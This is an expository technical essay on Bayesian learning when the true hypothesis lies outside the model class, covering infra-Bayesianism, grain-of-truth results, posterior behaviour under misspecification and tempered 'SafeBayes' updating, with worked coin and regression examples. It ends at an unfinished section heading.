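# Learning and deciding when the truth is outside the model class: nonrealizable settings and infra-Bayesianism

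## What a nonrealizable setting is

Learning theory studies how a reasoner, human or machine, can use evidence to make predictions and decisions. The reasoner starts with a hypothesis class (statisticians say model class), the set of descriptions of the world it can consider, and uses the evidence to weigh them against each other. Much of the theory assumes that one member of the class is exactly right, and a setting with this assumption is called realizable. Without the assumption, the setting is called nonrealizable or agnostic. Statisticians use the term misspecification when the class does leave out the truth.

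The assumption matters a lot to Bayesian reasoning because Bayes' rule only moves probability among hypotheses already on the list. Infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to rebuild Bayesian learning and decision-making without this assumption. Vanessa Kosoy, of the Technion and the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), originated most of the ideas. Alexander Appel, also of CORAL, who writes online as Diffractor, turned proof sketches into full proofs. Diffractor's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) describes their aim as good behaviour from a learner that assumes only that its environment has some easy-to-compute properties. They hope eventually to apply guarantees of this kind to AI.

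### A learner with three hypotheses

Suppose that someone tosses a coin again and again, and that a learner considers three hypotheses about it: the coin lands heads with probability 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Having no reason to favour any of them, the learner gives each a prior probability of 1/3. The first toss comes up heads. Bayes' rule is

P(h | e) = P(e | h) P(h) / P(e),

where h is a hypothesis and e the evidence. In practice the learner multiplies each prior by the probability that the hypothesis gave to heads, which yields 1/12, 2/12 and 3/12, and then rescales the three numbers so that they sum to one. The posterior probabilities are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The learner's forecast of heads on the next toss, an average over the three hypotheses, rises from 1/2 to 7/12.

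This is conditioning, the standard Bayesian update, and the learner repeats it after every toss. If the coin's bias is 0.75, the weight on that hypothesis tends to one and the forecasts converge to the true probability. Convergence theorems extend this to far more complicated environments, but they require the prior to give the true hypothesis positive probability, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) calls this the strong version. Its weaker version requires only that the learner's overall forecast never give probability zero to an event that has positive probability in the true environment.

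### Low prior, zero prior, missing hypothesis

People who say that a Bayesian "had a bad prior" may mean any of three faults, some far more harmful than others.

The mildest problem is a low prior on the truth. Suppose a learner gives probability 0.001 to a coin's true bias of 0.75 and 0.999 to the coin being fair. The learner's probability for any sequence of tosses is an average over the hypotheses, weighted by their priors, so it is always at least 0.001 times the probability that the true hypothesis gives to that sequence. Taking logarithms shows that the learner's total loss in predictive accuracy, compared with someone who believed the true hypothesis from the start, is at most log(1/0.001), or about ten bits, however many tosses follow. In this example, it takes about fifty tosses, on average, for the learner to consider the two hypotheses equally likely. Demski and Garrabrant (2019)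 point out in *Embedded Agency* that the same argument bounds the loss relative to every hypothesis the learner considers, true or not, so a Bayesian keeps some protection even when the truth is missing, though only for its predictions.

A zero prior is worse. Conditioning multiplies, and zero times anything is zero, so a learner who rules out the 0.75 coin at the start will still rule it out after a thousand heads in a row. But the learner is perfectly able to describe such a coin, and the cure is to move a sliver of probability onto it before the tossing begins. (A learner who spreads the prior smoothly over all biases from 0 to 1 also gives zero to each exact value. That does no harm, since every neighbourhood of the true value has positive weight.)

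Now suppose the coin is sticky, so that nine times in ten it repeats its previous result. In the long run half the tosses are heads, so the learner with three hypotheses becomes nearly certain that the coin is fair and keeps forecasting 1/2. Someone who knew how the coin behaves would predict nine tosses in ten correctly. Changing the prior doesn't help, because all three hypotheses treat the tosses as independent, and they aren't. *Things Bayes can't do* (2016) gives a related general result. In the realizable case, if any predictor succeeds then some prior succeeds too, but in some nonrealizable problems every prior fails. Demski and Garrabrant list other problems besides poor forecasts, including a posterior that oscillates forever, badly wrong estimates of an average, and mistaken conclusions about what causes what.

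One could add "sticky coin" to the list, but the important question is whether a learner could keep adding hypotheses until the list was certain to include the truth.

### Why the truth is usually missing

Hilary Putnam found a limit to this while criticizing Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. The tosser can cheat by computing the learner's forecast before each toss and laying the coin down the other way: tails if the learner's probability of heads is 1/2 or more, heads otherwise. Against the three-hypothesis learner, the forecast starts at 1/2, so the tosser lays down tails. The forecast falls to 5/12, so heads comes next, which brings the forecast back to 1/2. The result is tails, heads, tails, heads forever. The pattern is very simple, yet the learner never gives the next outcome a probability above 1/2. Adding "strict alternation" to the learner's list of hypotheses changes its forecasts,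 and therefore the tosser's choices, and the new sequence is missing from the new list.

If the learner is a computer program, the tosser can be one too, so every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) generalizes this argument to show that, roughly, a universal predictor cannot both learn every computable pattern and be computable itself.

That proves only that something is always missing. Nature is not a spiteful tosser, so the actual world could still be among the things a good learner can describe. Kosoy and Appel think it isn't, because describing it would take too much computation. A Bayesian has to evaluate every hypothesis, so each must need less computation than the learner has. The physical world needs far more. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue that an exact description of it would have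 an astronomically large number of states, and that any family of hypotheses containing one would be intractable. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Kosoy said that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". They give this probability one because it is true under all their hypotheses.

An agent inside the world cannot make its setting realizable by growing larger. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) model an agent as a finite patch of a much larger computation, such as a pattern of cells on the unbounded grid of Conway's Game of Life. They prove that some sequences of inputs and outputs are beyond any such agent because its memory is finite. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized Bayesian agent, has a prior that covers every computable environment.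 As Demski and Garrabrant stress, this is possible only because AIXI is outside those environments and bigger than they are. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so a world that contains it is also uncomputable and is not covered by its prior.

A learner that is part of the world it models faces additional problems. A complete model of that world would have to include a complete model of the learner, which would be as big as the learner itself. The learner's forecasts can also change what they forecast. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a mapmaker charting an unfinished road, whose builders look at the map and then deliberately build the road so that the map is wrong. *Physical limits of inference* (2007) proves that for any device that infers facts about the universe it belongs to, there is some yes-or-no question it cannot reliably answer. This is true even in a deterministic universe without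 chaos, and extra computing power would not remove the limit, even if it made the device more powerful than any Turing machine. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) shows that two separate devices of this kind cannot each infer the other's conclusions.

Those theorems are about answers that are right every time. A Bayesian needs only the right probabilities, and here the argument from self-reference is weaker than it first looks. The test is a game that Kosoy and Pathak (2026) describe in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. Two learners, Alice and Bob, each assume that the other's strategy lies in some class H. The strategy that learns to do well against everything in H may lie outside H. If it does and Alice plays it, Bob has no hypothesis that matches her strategy. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised the question of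 finding a reasonably large class that contains its own best learners. This is called the grain of truth problem, and for two decades the results were mostly proofs of impossibility.

Wyeth and colleagues solve this problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle, and randomizes its answer wherever a definite one would lead to contradiction. They use it to construct a class that contains all computable strategies and the Bayes-optimal strategies for every reasonable prior over the class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses the same device for agents that predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. So reasoners who model each other can, in principle, all have the truth in their class.

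The strategies in this class are only limit-computable, which means that a program can approximate them ever more closely, but no one can tell at any point how close it has come. Demski and Garrabrant note that agents built on reflective oracles need unlimited processing power. Kosoy and Pathak, writing later, still call the search for a "general and natural" class an open problem. The problem can be open even though this class exists, if what is missing is a class that a real agent could use. Self-reference alone therefore does not force the truth out of the hypothesis class, but keeping the truth in the class looks very hard for a reasoner with limited computation, as all real reasoners are.

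### Identifying a function without computing it

The argument from computation has a weakness. A learner smaller than the world might still hold a short, correct description of it, such as the true laws of physics and the starting state, but be unable to compute what follows. It is unclear why a learner would need to simulate a hypothesis to learn that it is true.

A commenter on Brittany Gelb's 2025 post *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* argued that the difficulty of learning depends on how complex the whole hypothesis class is, not on how hard its individual members are to compute. In the commenter's example, an unknown function assigns a whole number to every graph (a set of points, some of them joined by lines), and the class contains two hypotheses about that function. Under the first, the number is the size of the graph's largest clique, a group of points all joined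 to each other. Under the second, it is the size of the largest independent set, a group of points with no two joined. Both numbers are NP-hard to compute, so an efficient learner cannot in general evaluate either hypothesis on large graphs. But a learner that can choose which graphs to ask about needs only one question to identify the function. It can ask about a graph of n points, with n greater than one, in which every pair is joined. The answer is n under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second.

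Kosoy replied that this is true but mostly irrelevant. Outside contrived examples, a class that is feasible to learn rarely contains hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. To defend realizability this way, someone would have to write down a class that is feasible to learn and contains an exact description of the real universe, without already knowing nearly everything about the universe. People build learning algorithms because they lack that knowledge or because putting it in by hand is too much work, so the class has to be very broad and mostly uninformative.

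Kosoy judges this plausible but offers no theorem for it. It seems right about the example, where all the hard work went into narrowing the possibilities to two before the learner began. Even once the learner knows that the function is "largest clique", it cannot predict its value for the next big graph. A Bayesian forecaster needs that prediction at every step, both to act and to update.

### A coin with a bias between 0.4 and 0.6

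A learner that cannot describe the world completely may still know true things about it. For example, it might know only that a coin's probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. It then has no grounds for calling 0.45 more likely than 0.55, or for calling them equally likely. When a learner has no grounds for assigning a single probability, its uncertainty is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight.

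A credal set represents such a state of knowledge. It is a closed convex set of probability distributions, used in place of a single one. Here it contains every bias from 0.4 to 0.6. "Closed" means that the endpoints belong to it, and "convex" that any mixture of two members is also a member. The lower expectation of a quantity is the smallest expected value that any distribution in the set gives. In symbols, for a credal set Ψ and a payoff f,

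E_Ψ[f] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[f].

A ticket that pays 1 if the coin lands heads therefore has a lower expectation of 0.4. So does a ticket that pays 1 on tails, since the chance of tails might also be as low as 0.4. Together the two tickets always pay exactly 1, but their lower expectations add up to only 0.8, so no single probability could produce both. A Bayesian with an even prior over the same interval would value each ticket at 0.5. The maximin rule is to choose the policy with the highest lower expectation. A later case, about bets offered by a better predictor, covers the dispute over whether this rule is wise or too pessimistic.

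Regret is the gap between what a learner earned and what a stated benchmark would have earned. Suppose that in each of 100 rounds the learner can take either a sure 0.3 or the ticket on heads, and has two hypotheses: the bias is between 0.4 and 0.6, or it is between 0.1 and 0.2. The first is true. Someone who knew only that would take the ticket every time and could count on 0.4 a round, or 40 in total. Kosoy and Pathak use this as their benchmark. If V* is the best worst-case reward per round under the true hypothesis, the regret over T rounds is T·V* minus the learner's expected total. A learner that takes the sure 0.3 for 20 rounds before working out which hypothesis holds can count on 6 plus 32, or 38, so its regret is 2.

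Appel and Kosoy take the largest such gap over every environment the hypothesis allows, including those where the bias changes from round to round, within the interval, in response to the learner's past actions. Regret can also be measured against someone who knows the exact bias, which gives a different figure. If the bias is a steady 0.6, that person would earn 60 on average and the same learner would earn 54, so the regret is 6.

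## A coin with ever longer runs, where Bayesian prediction never settles

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known guarantee for a Bayesian who has not ruled out the truth. Let Q be the true probability distribution over infinite sequences of observations, and let P be the learner's own distribution, averaged over all its hypotheses. The theorem requires only the weaker version of a grain of truth, in which the learner rules out nothing that could really happen:

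P(A) = 0 implies Q(A) = 0, for every event A.

Mathematicians write this as Q ≪ P. If it holds, then with true probability one,

sup over A of |P(A | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(A | x₁, …, xₙ)| → 0,

where x₁, …, xₙ are the first n observations. In words, take the event on which the learner's forecast is furthest from the true probability, however far in the future that event lies, and even there the gap shrinks to nothing. The strong version, a positive prior on the true hypothesis, is always enough.

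The proof in QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* tracks the ratio of the true probability of the observations so far to the learner's probability for them. With a prior of w on the truth, this ratio cannot exceed 1/w, the same bound that limits the loss from a low prior. More generally, the condition Q ≪ P makes the ratio settle at a finite, positive value. If the learner kept disagreeing with the truth about what comes next, the ratio would keep changing, so the disagreement has to fade. The theorem is called "merging of opinions" because Q can also be a second person's beliefs. Two people who agree about which events are possible will end up with nearly the same forecasts, however differently they started.

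### Three coins and one rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability of heads on the next flip as

(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2).

It is the forecast of a Bayesian who assumes the flips are independent, the coin has some fixed bias, and all biases from 0 to 1 are equally likely beforehand. Brittany Gelb applies it to three coins in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*.

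The first coin has a fixed bias. By the law of large numbers, the fraction of heads tends to that bias, and so does Laplace's forecast. QuantEcon simulated two learners with lopsided priors, one starting with a forecast of 1/9 for heads and the other with 8/9. After 600 flips of a coin with bias 0.65, their forecasts for the next flip were about 0.01 apart.

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't cover this success. A smooth prior assigns probability zero to each exact bias, so it also assigns probability zero to the event "the long-run fraction of heads is exactly 0.65", which is certain to happen. The learner keeps assigning zero to events of this kind however many flips it sees, but its forecasts for the next flip still converge. *Compatible Measures and Merging* (Lehrer and Smorodinsky, 1996) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a weaker kind of merging that would satisfy most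 forecasters, which requires agreement only about the near future and only at nearly all times.

The second coin strictly alternates. After an even number of flips, Laplace's rule gives exactly 1/2, and after an odd number it leans towards the side that just came up, by an amount that shrinks towards zero. Gelb counts this as a reasonable approximation, which it is for estimating the number of heads in the next thousand flips. But it's useless for betting on single flips, just as the three-hypothesis learner's forecasts were against the tosser who cheats.

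The third coin gives 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, each run twice as long as the one before.

| Flips so far | Heads so far | Forecast of heads | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2 tails |
| 3 | 1 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 4 heads |
| 7 | 5 | 6/9 = 2/3 | 8 tails |
| 15 | 5 | 6/17 ≈ 0.35 | 16 heads |
| 31 | 21 | 22/33 = 2/3 | 32 tails |
| 63 | 21 | 22/65 ≈ 0.34 | 64 heads |

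The forecast for heads is exactly 2/3 after every run of heads and gets ever closer to 1/3 after the runs of tails, so it always leans hardest towards one side just as the coin turns to the other. The learner needs 11 of the 32 tails to bring its forecast back down to 1/2, then 21 of the next 64 heads to bring it back up, and these stretches in which it favours the wrong side roughly double each time. The learner gives the first 31 flips a probability of about one in 1.4 billion. Someone who said 1/2 every time would have given them one in 2.1 billion, which is hardly worse. Someone who expected each flip to repeat the last would have been wrong only five times from the second flip to the sixty-third.

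More data makes the learner more confident but no more accurate. After 2,047 flips, it is 95% sure that the coin's probability of heads is between about 0.65 and 0.69, but the next 2,048 flips are all tails.

All of the learner's hypotheses imply that the fraction of heads will settle, so whatever its prior over biases, the learner is certain that it will, but with the third coin it never does. Although the alternating coin also behaves in ways to which the learner gives probability zero, its fraction of heads settles, so the forecast does too.

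A wider class would cure this particular coin. A learner whose hypotheses were about how often the coin repeats its last result would soon expect repetition nearly every time. But then the same trouble can return one level up, with a coin that repeats its previous result once, reverses it twice, repeats it four times, reverses it eight times and so on. Now the rate of repetition swings between 1/3 and 2/3. (Some forecasting methods do have guarantees for every sequence, and a later case, on combining several forecasters, takes them up.)

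### The closest hypothesis

The alternating coin suggests what a Bayesian learns when the truth is missing, namely whichever hypothesis comes nearest to it. The relevant notion of nearness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution Q and a hypothesis h about a single observation y, it is

D(Q ‖ h) = Σ Q(y) log( Q(y) / h(y) ),

summed over the possible values of y. With logarithms to base 2, this is the number of bits per observation by which h predicts worse, on average, than the true probabilities would. It is zero only when h and Q are the same, and infinite if h gives probability zero to something that can happen.

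Suppose a coin's flips are independent with bias 0.6, and a learner considers only the biases 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Their divergences from the true bias are about 0.395, 0.029 and 0.078 bits. Each flip adds on average 0.049 bits of evidence for 0.5 over 0.75, so after 1,000 flips the odds favoring 0.5 will typically be around 2⁴⁹ to one, and the learner will be almost certain that the coin is fair.

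Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that for independent data, under some restrictions on the hypotheses, the posterior concentrates on the set of hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to far larger classes of hypotheses and worked out how fast the posterior converges.

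The set can have more than one member, and Berk showed that the posterior need not settle within it. Suppose the coin is fair and the learner considers only 1/4 and 3/4 as the probability of heads, with equal priors. Both are equally far from the truth. The odds in favour of 3/4 are 3 raised to the power (heads − tails), and the lead of heads over tails wanders without limit in both directions. The learner therefore becomes nearly certain of one hypothesis, then of the other, forever. *Pathwise Concentration Bounds for Bayesian Beliefs* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) applies the same two hypotheses to a strictly alternating coin, where the odds are 3 to 1 after each head and even after each tail, however long the sequence.

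More data generally doesn't help, as Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*. Data can overcome a poor prior, but it doesn't change which hypothesis is closest to the truth. Jewson also warns that closeness in this sense depends heavily on rare events, because the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as a hypothesis's probability for what happened approaches zero. For example, if a coin lands heads 99 times in 100 and a learner considers only "always heads" and "fair", the first tail eliminates "always heads", and the learner gives heads a probability of 1/2 from then on.

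### When observations depend on each other

Berk's theorem needs independent observations, which rules out most of the sequences that anyone would want to forecast. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, replaced independence with weaker conditions. One is that each hypothesis h has a long-run divergence rate,

r(h) = lim (1/n) E[ log( Q(x₁, …, xₙ) / h(x₁, …, xₙ) ) ],

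where E is the average over everything that the true process might produce. The other is that on the sequence that actually occurs, the same quantity without the averaging tends to r(h) with probability one. This second condition is an ergodic property, meaning that one long enough stretch of observations is representative of the whole process. Shalizi says it is hard to see how Bayesian updating could succeed if a hypothesis's past performance were no guide to its future.

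There are also conditions on the prior, which mustn't put too much weight on hypotheses whose performance takes a very long time to show. The worst offenders are hypotheses on which the data seen so far will repeat endlessly. One of these always fits the past perfectly, and it is always about to fail. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, constructed a case where something like this ruins a common Bayesian method for sorting items into two categories. The method assumes that a classifier is equally likely to err on every item, but in their example some items are easy and others hard. There is one good classifier, wrong on 20% of items, and an infinite supply of poor ones that get the easy items right and do no better than guessing on the hard ones. However much data arrives, some poor classifier far down the list has guessed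 every hard item correctly so far, and its perfect record beats the good classifier's honest one. The Bayesian's error rate on new items can stay as high as about 36%. A simple non-Bayesian rule that penalizes unlikely classifiers more heavily does reach 20%. (The next case, a regression with uneven noise, has a similar failure in a much more ordinary setting.)

If all the conditions hold, the posterior probability of any group of hypotheses tends to zero unless the group contains hypotheses as close to the truth as any in the class, or arbitrarily near to that. Shalizi also bounds the error of the learner's forecasts for the next observation, using the squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions. The forecasts' distance from the true probabilities, measured this way, is eventually no more than the smallest divergence rate in the class, calculated with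 natural logarithms.

That bound implies that forecasts can become accurate even when the class leaves out the truth, if it contains ever better approximations to it. Shalizi's example is a random sequence of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length. The class contains every hypothesis in which the next symbol depends on some fixed number of previous symbols and both symbols always have positive probability. None of these hypotheses is true, because predicting the next symbol after a run of 1s requires knowing whether their count is odd or even, and the run can be longer than any fixed memory. The posterior never settles, because a longer memory is always better, but the forecasts converge to the true probabilities. The learner still always gives some probability to a single 1 between two 0s, which is impossible in the true process.

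So a restless posterior is not what spoils the forecasts for the third coin. What goes wrong there is that the divergence rates don't exist. The coin is deterministic, so the true probability of what happens is always 1, and the averages in Shalizi's first condition are the same numbers as the actual results in the second. For a hypothesis with bias b, the loss per flip after n flips is

−f log b − (1 − f) log(1 − b),

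where f is the fraction of heads so far. If f settles, so does the loss. For the alternating coin f tends to 1/2, and the lowest loss is one bit per flip, at b = 1/2. For the third coin f goes on swinging between about 2/3 and 1/3. The hypothesis b = 0.75 has then lost about 0.94 bits per flip at the end of each long run of heads, and about 1.47 at the end of each long run of tails. The fair-coin hypothesis always loses exactly 1. Which of the two looks better depends on when the learner checks, and this never stops being so. Both of Shalizi's conditions fail, for every bias except 1/2.

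The posterior's behavior in the meantime follows from a theorem that Fudenberg and colleagues proved for every data sequence, whatever process produced it. If a learner treats the observations as independent, its posterior concentrates exponentially fast on the hypotheses closest to the frequencies observed so far. With an even prior over all biases, the closest hypothesis is f, so the learner follows f from 2/3 to 1/3 and back.

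### Acting on the closest hypothesis

Even when the learner finds the closest hypothesis, acting on it may be a mistake. In the earlier example, the coin has bias 0.6 and the learner has become certain that it is fair. Before every flip, the learner can now buy a ticket that costs 0.55 and pays 1 on heads. The ticket is worth 0.6, but the learner values it at 0.5 and refuses, forgoing an average profit of 50 over 1,000 flips. A learner who believed in a bias of 0.75 would have bought every ticket, although that hypothesis is further from the truth. This is possible because the profit depends only on whether the forecast is above or below the price, whereas divergence measures the quality of the forecast over all outcomes.

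The problem gets worse when the learner's choices determine what it sees. Gelb notes that even in the realizable setting, merging covers only the observations that follow from the learner's own choices, so its beliefs about the results of other choices can stay wrong. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, studied this with two actions and two hypotheses, both of which may be false. Their learner uses Thompson sampling, a popular method that randomly draws a hypothesis from the current posterior in each round and takes the action that is best under that hypothesis.

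One of their illustrations is a firm choosing between two prices. To put numbers on it, suppose that the low price actually earns 1 a day on average and the high price 2. On hypothesis A the low price earns 1 and the high price 0, and on hypothesis B the low price earns 0 and the high price 2. Whichever price the firm charges, the sales figures support the hypothesis under which that price is better, A for the low price and B for the high one. The firm will settle on one of the two, and which one depends on luck in the early days. If it settles on A, it loses 1 a day for good, because all the data it collects at the low price supports A.

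In a modified example, each hypothesis is right about the price it ranks lower but overestimates earnings at the price it ranks higher. Under A, the low price earns 3 and the high price 2, while under B, the low price earns 1 and the high price 4. Charging the low price then produces evidence for B, and charging the high price produces evidence for A. Dai and colleagues proved that the posterior never converges in this situation. The firm switches between the two prices forever, even though the market never changes, and its regret relative to always charging the better price grows in proportion to time.

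## A regression with uneven noise, and Bayesian updating at a reduced rate

Linear regression predicts a number Y from a weighted sum of inputs. The standard version assumes that the noise around this sum has the same variance at every point, but data often violate this assumption. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, describe a simple case in which uneven noise badly misleads a Bayesian learner, even though it doesn't move the line the learner is trying to find.

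### Easy points that ruin the fit

In their main experiment, a fair coin toss decides the kind of each observation. On tails, a computer draws 50 inputs independently from a standard normal distribution and sets

Y = 0.1 (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) + noise,

where the noise is normal with variance 1/20. On heads, all the inputs and Y are exactly zero. These "easy" points have no noise at all and lie exactly on the true regression function.

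The learner averages over 51 linear models, M₀ to M₅₀, where M_p uses the first p inputs, with a prior that favours models with few inputs. Each hypothesis within a model specifies the coefficients and a single noise variance σ² for all points. M₄ contains the true regression function, and its best hypothesis has the right coefficients and σ² = 1/40, the average of the true variances 0 and 1/20. Of all the hypotheses in the class, this one is closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence and has the smallest expected squared error, also 1/40. Its σ² therefore matches its expected squared error averaged over all points, and the class is wrong only in assuming that the noise variance is the same at every point.

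Grünwald and van Ommen fed the learner one observation at a time and averaged the results over 30 runs. Up to about 100 observations, the learner's squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis, according to their supplementary material. Ignoring the data and always predicting zero would have given an error only 1.8 times the best. The posterior favoured models with far too many inputs, and the learner's predictions were much less accurate than the posterior implied. The learner recovered with enough data, but recovery took much longer with 100 candidate inputs than with 50. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that it would never recover with infinitely many inputs. In a control experiment with no easy points and a noise variance of 1/40 throughout, the same learner did very well, and doubling the number of inputs made no difference.

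In a variant, the inputs are polynomials in a single number and the true curve is flat. After 100 observations, about half of them easy, the Bayesian's curve has large wiggles. If the learner throws away the easy points and keeps only the noisy ones, it fits the flat curve well.

### A mixture that beats all its members

At an easy point every input is zero, so the coefficients don't affect the prediction, and a hypothesis with a small σ² has a very high likelihood there. At noisy points a small σ² gives a low likelihood unless the fitted function passes close to the data, which it can do if it has enough coefficients. The posterior therefore shifts towards complicated hypotheses with little noise. Each of these predicts new noisy points badly, but their predictions differ at those points, so their average is a wide distribution. The average is narrow at zero, where the predictions agree.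 The mixture reproduces the uneven noise, which no single hypothesis in the class can do.

This explains how the learner can predict so poorly despite the earlier bound on a Bayesian's total logarithmic loss (the sum of −log of the probability or density it gave to each outcome) relative to any hypothesis it considers. For a single hypothesis in this class, good logarithmic loss also means good squared error, because

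expected log loss = (expected squared error) / 2σ² + ½ log(2πσ²).

But the equation doesn't hold for mixtures. The learner's mixture has a better logarithmic loss than any of its members, even though its mean regression function is poor. This is a problem only if the learner needs something besides a good logarithmic loss.

Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because a lower logarithmic loss allows a shorter encoding of the data. In one run, after about 90 observations, the mixture's logarithmic loss was more than 30 units lower than that of the best single hypothesis. A Bayesian who believed the model and the prior would have given a gap this large a probability below e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

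Hypercompression requires a class in which some mixture is closer to the truth than every member. Two coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8 form such a class if the true bias is 0.5. Each hypothesis loses 0.32 bits per toss relative to the truth, and an even mixture loses nothing. Hypercompression cannot happen if the class is convex, meaning that it contains all its mixtures. The regression class is not convex, although it looks convex because one can average coefficients. A mixture of two bell curves with different centres can have two humps, and no hypothesis in the class has two.

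### Giving the data less weight

The proposed repair is to raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior(h) ∝ prior(h) × likelihood(h)^η.

With η = 1 this is conditioning, and with η = 0 the posterior stays equal to the prior. Values in between give a tempered posterior. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), a longer first version of the paper, uses the coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8 as a simple model class. Suppose the two coins have equal priors and the tosses give three heads and one tail.

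| | η = 1 | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood^η for bias 0.8 | 0.1024 | 0.32 |
| Likelihood^η for bias 0.2 | 0.0064 | 0.08 |
| Odds for 0.8 over 0.2 | 16 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Posterior probability of 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Forecast of heads | 0.76 | 0.68 |

At η = 0.5 each toss counts as half a toss. That doesn't change which of these two coins is more probable, but in the regression it can change which model is more probable, because the prior's preference for few inputs now has more weight relative to the data.

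Updating at a reduced rate also helps for a deeper reason, which is that a poor hypothesis can more easily get far ahead by luck when the truth is outside the class. In a realizable setting, the ratio of a false hypothesis's likelihood to the true one's changes by a factor that averages at most 1 per observation, so the chance that the ratio ever reaches K is at most 1/K. When the truth is missing, the comparison is with the closest hypothesis instead, and this bound can fail. If a coin's true bias is 0.6 and the hypotheses are 0.2 and 0.8, the closer one is 0.8. Each head divides the odds for 0.2 over 0.8 by 4 and each tail multiplies them by 4, an average factor of 0.6 × ¼ + 0.4 × 4 = 1.75. With only these two hypotheses, 0.2 will still lose in the long run. But in a huge class, at any time some poor hypothesis may be on a lucky streak, as happened with the classifiers in the previous case.

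With a learning rate of η the average factor is 0.6 × 4^(−η) + 0.4 × 4^η, which is at most 1 once η is below about 0.29. Grünwald and van Ommen show what follows from this in general. Let Q be the true distribution and h* the closest hypothesis, and replace every hypothesis h by

Q(y) × (h(y) / h*(y))^η.

Below the critical rate, each replacement is a valid probability distribution (if its total is less than 1, an extra outcome that never occurs can account for the rest). The replacement for h* is Q itself, so the new class contains the truth. Writing this class down requires knowing Q, but Q cancels out of Bayes' rule, and ordinary conditioning on the new class gives exactly the tempered posterior on the old one. The theorems for the realizable setting therefore apply. Under their usual conditions, the posterior concentrates on h*, but learning is slower by a factor of about 1/η.

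### How SafeBayes chooses the rate

The critical rate depends on the unknown truth, so the learner has to estimate it. In the experiments, this failed when the learner treated η as one more unknown and picked the value under which the Bayesian mixture predicted the data best. That method rewards the hypercompression that η is meant to prevent.

SafeBayes, an algorithm that Grünwald introduced in 2012, scores each candidate rate differently. In the main experiment the candidates run from 1 down to 1/256, each about 0.79 times the one before. For each candidate, the algorithm takes the observations in order. It computes the tempered posterior from the earlier observations, then records the average logarithmic loss on the next one of a single hypothesis drawn at random from that posterior. It chooses the rate with the smallest total loss. An even mixture of the two coins loses 1 bit per toss,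 but a randomly drawn coin loses 1.32 bits on average when heads and tails are equally common. A rate can therefore score well only if the posterior puts most of its weight on hypotheses that are good individually.

In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4 and avoided the wiggles. In the main experiment, it needed about twice as many observations to reach a given accuracy as in the control experiment, as one would expect when half the points carry almost no information. When the model class was correct, it did slightly worse than standard Bayes.

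Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they deliberately chose a nasty main example, but the same trouble appears on a smaller scale if the easy points have a little noise. Rianne de Heide also found it in real data, in daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and air pollution measurements from London, where SafeBayes substantially outperformed standard Bayes. Someone who wants only a low squared error can also choose η by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data as a test, provided that the test measures squared error.

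SafeBayes also has weaknesses. Its answer depends on the order of the data, even when the order means nothing. The proof that it works assumes a bound on how much any two hypotheses can disagree about the probability of an outcome, and the proof covers only an average of the posteriors from all the sample sizes so far.

### Putting a loss in place of the likelihood

Tempering is a special case of a broader method. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, argue that a person can rationally update beliefs about a quantity θ that is connected to the data only by a loss function. With a learning rate included, their rule is

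posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × exp(−η × total loss of θ on the data).

If the loss is −log likelihood, this is the tempered posterior. With other losses, θ doesn't have to describe how the data arose. Someone who wants the median income in a city can use the absolute error |y − θ|, whose average is smallest when θ is the median, without assuming anything about the shape of the income distribution.

The justification starts from a fact about standard Bayes. As Jewson explains, the ordinary posterior is the distribution q that minimizes

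(average of −log likelihood under q) + (divergence of q from the prior),

a compromise between fitting the data and staying near earlier beliefs. This holds whether or not any hypothesis is true, so one can keep the compromise and change the measure of fit. Using Kullback–Leibler divergence for the second term also makes the update coherent: processing the data in two batches gives the same result as processing it all at once.

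The learning rate now matters even more, because a loss has no natural scale. Measuring incomes in cents instead of dollars multiplies every absolute error by 100. The best θ is still the same income, but if η is unchanged, the posterior becomes far narrower. The learner therefore needs some other standard, drawn from the data, for how confident to be.

### What the learning rate can and cannot fix

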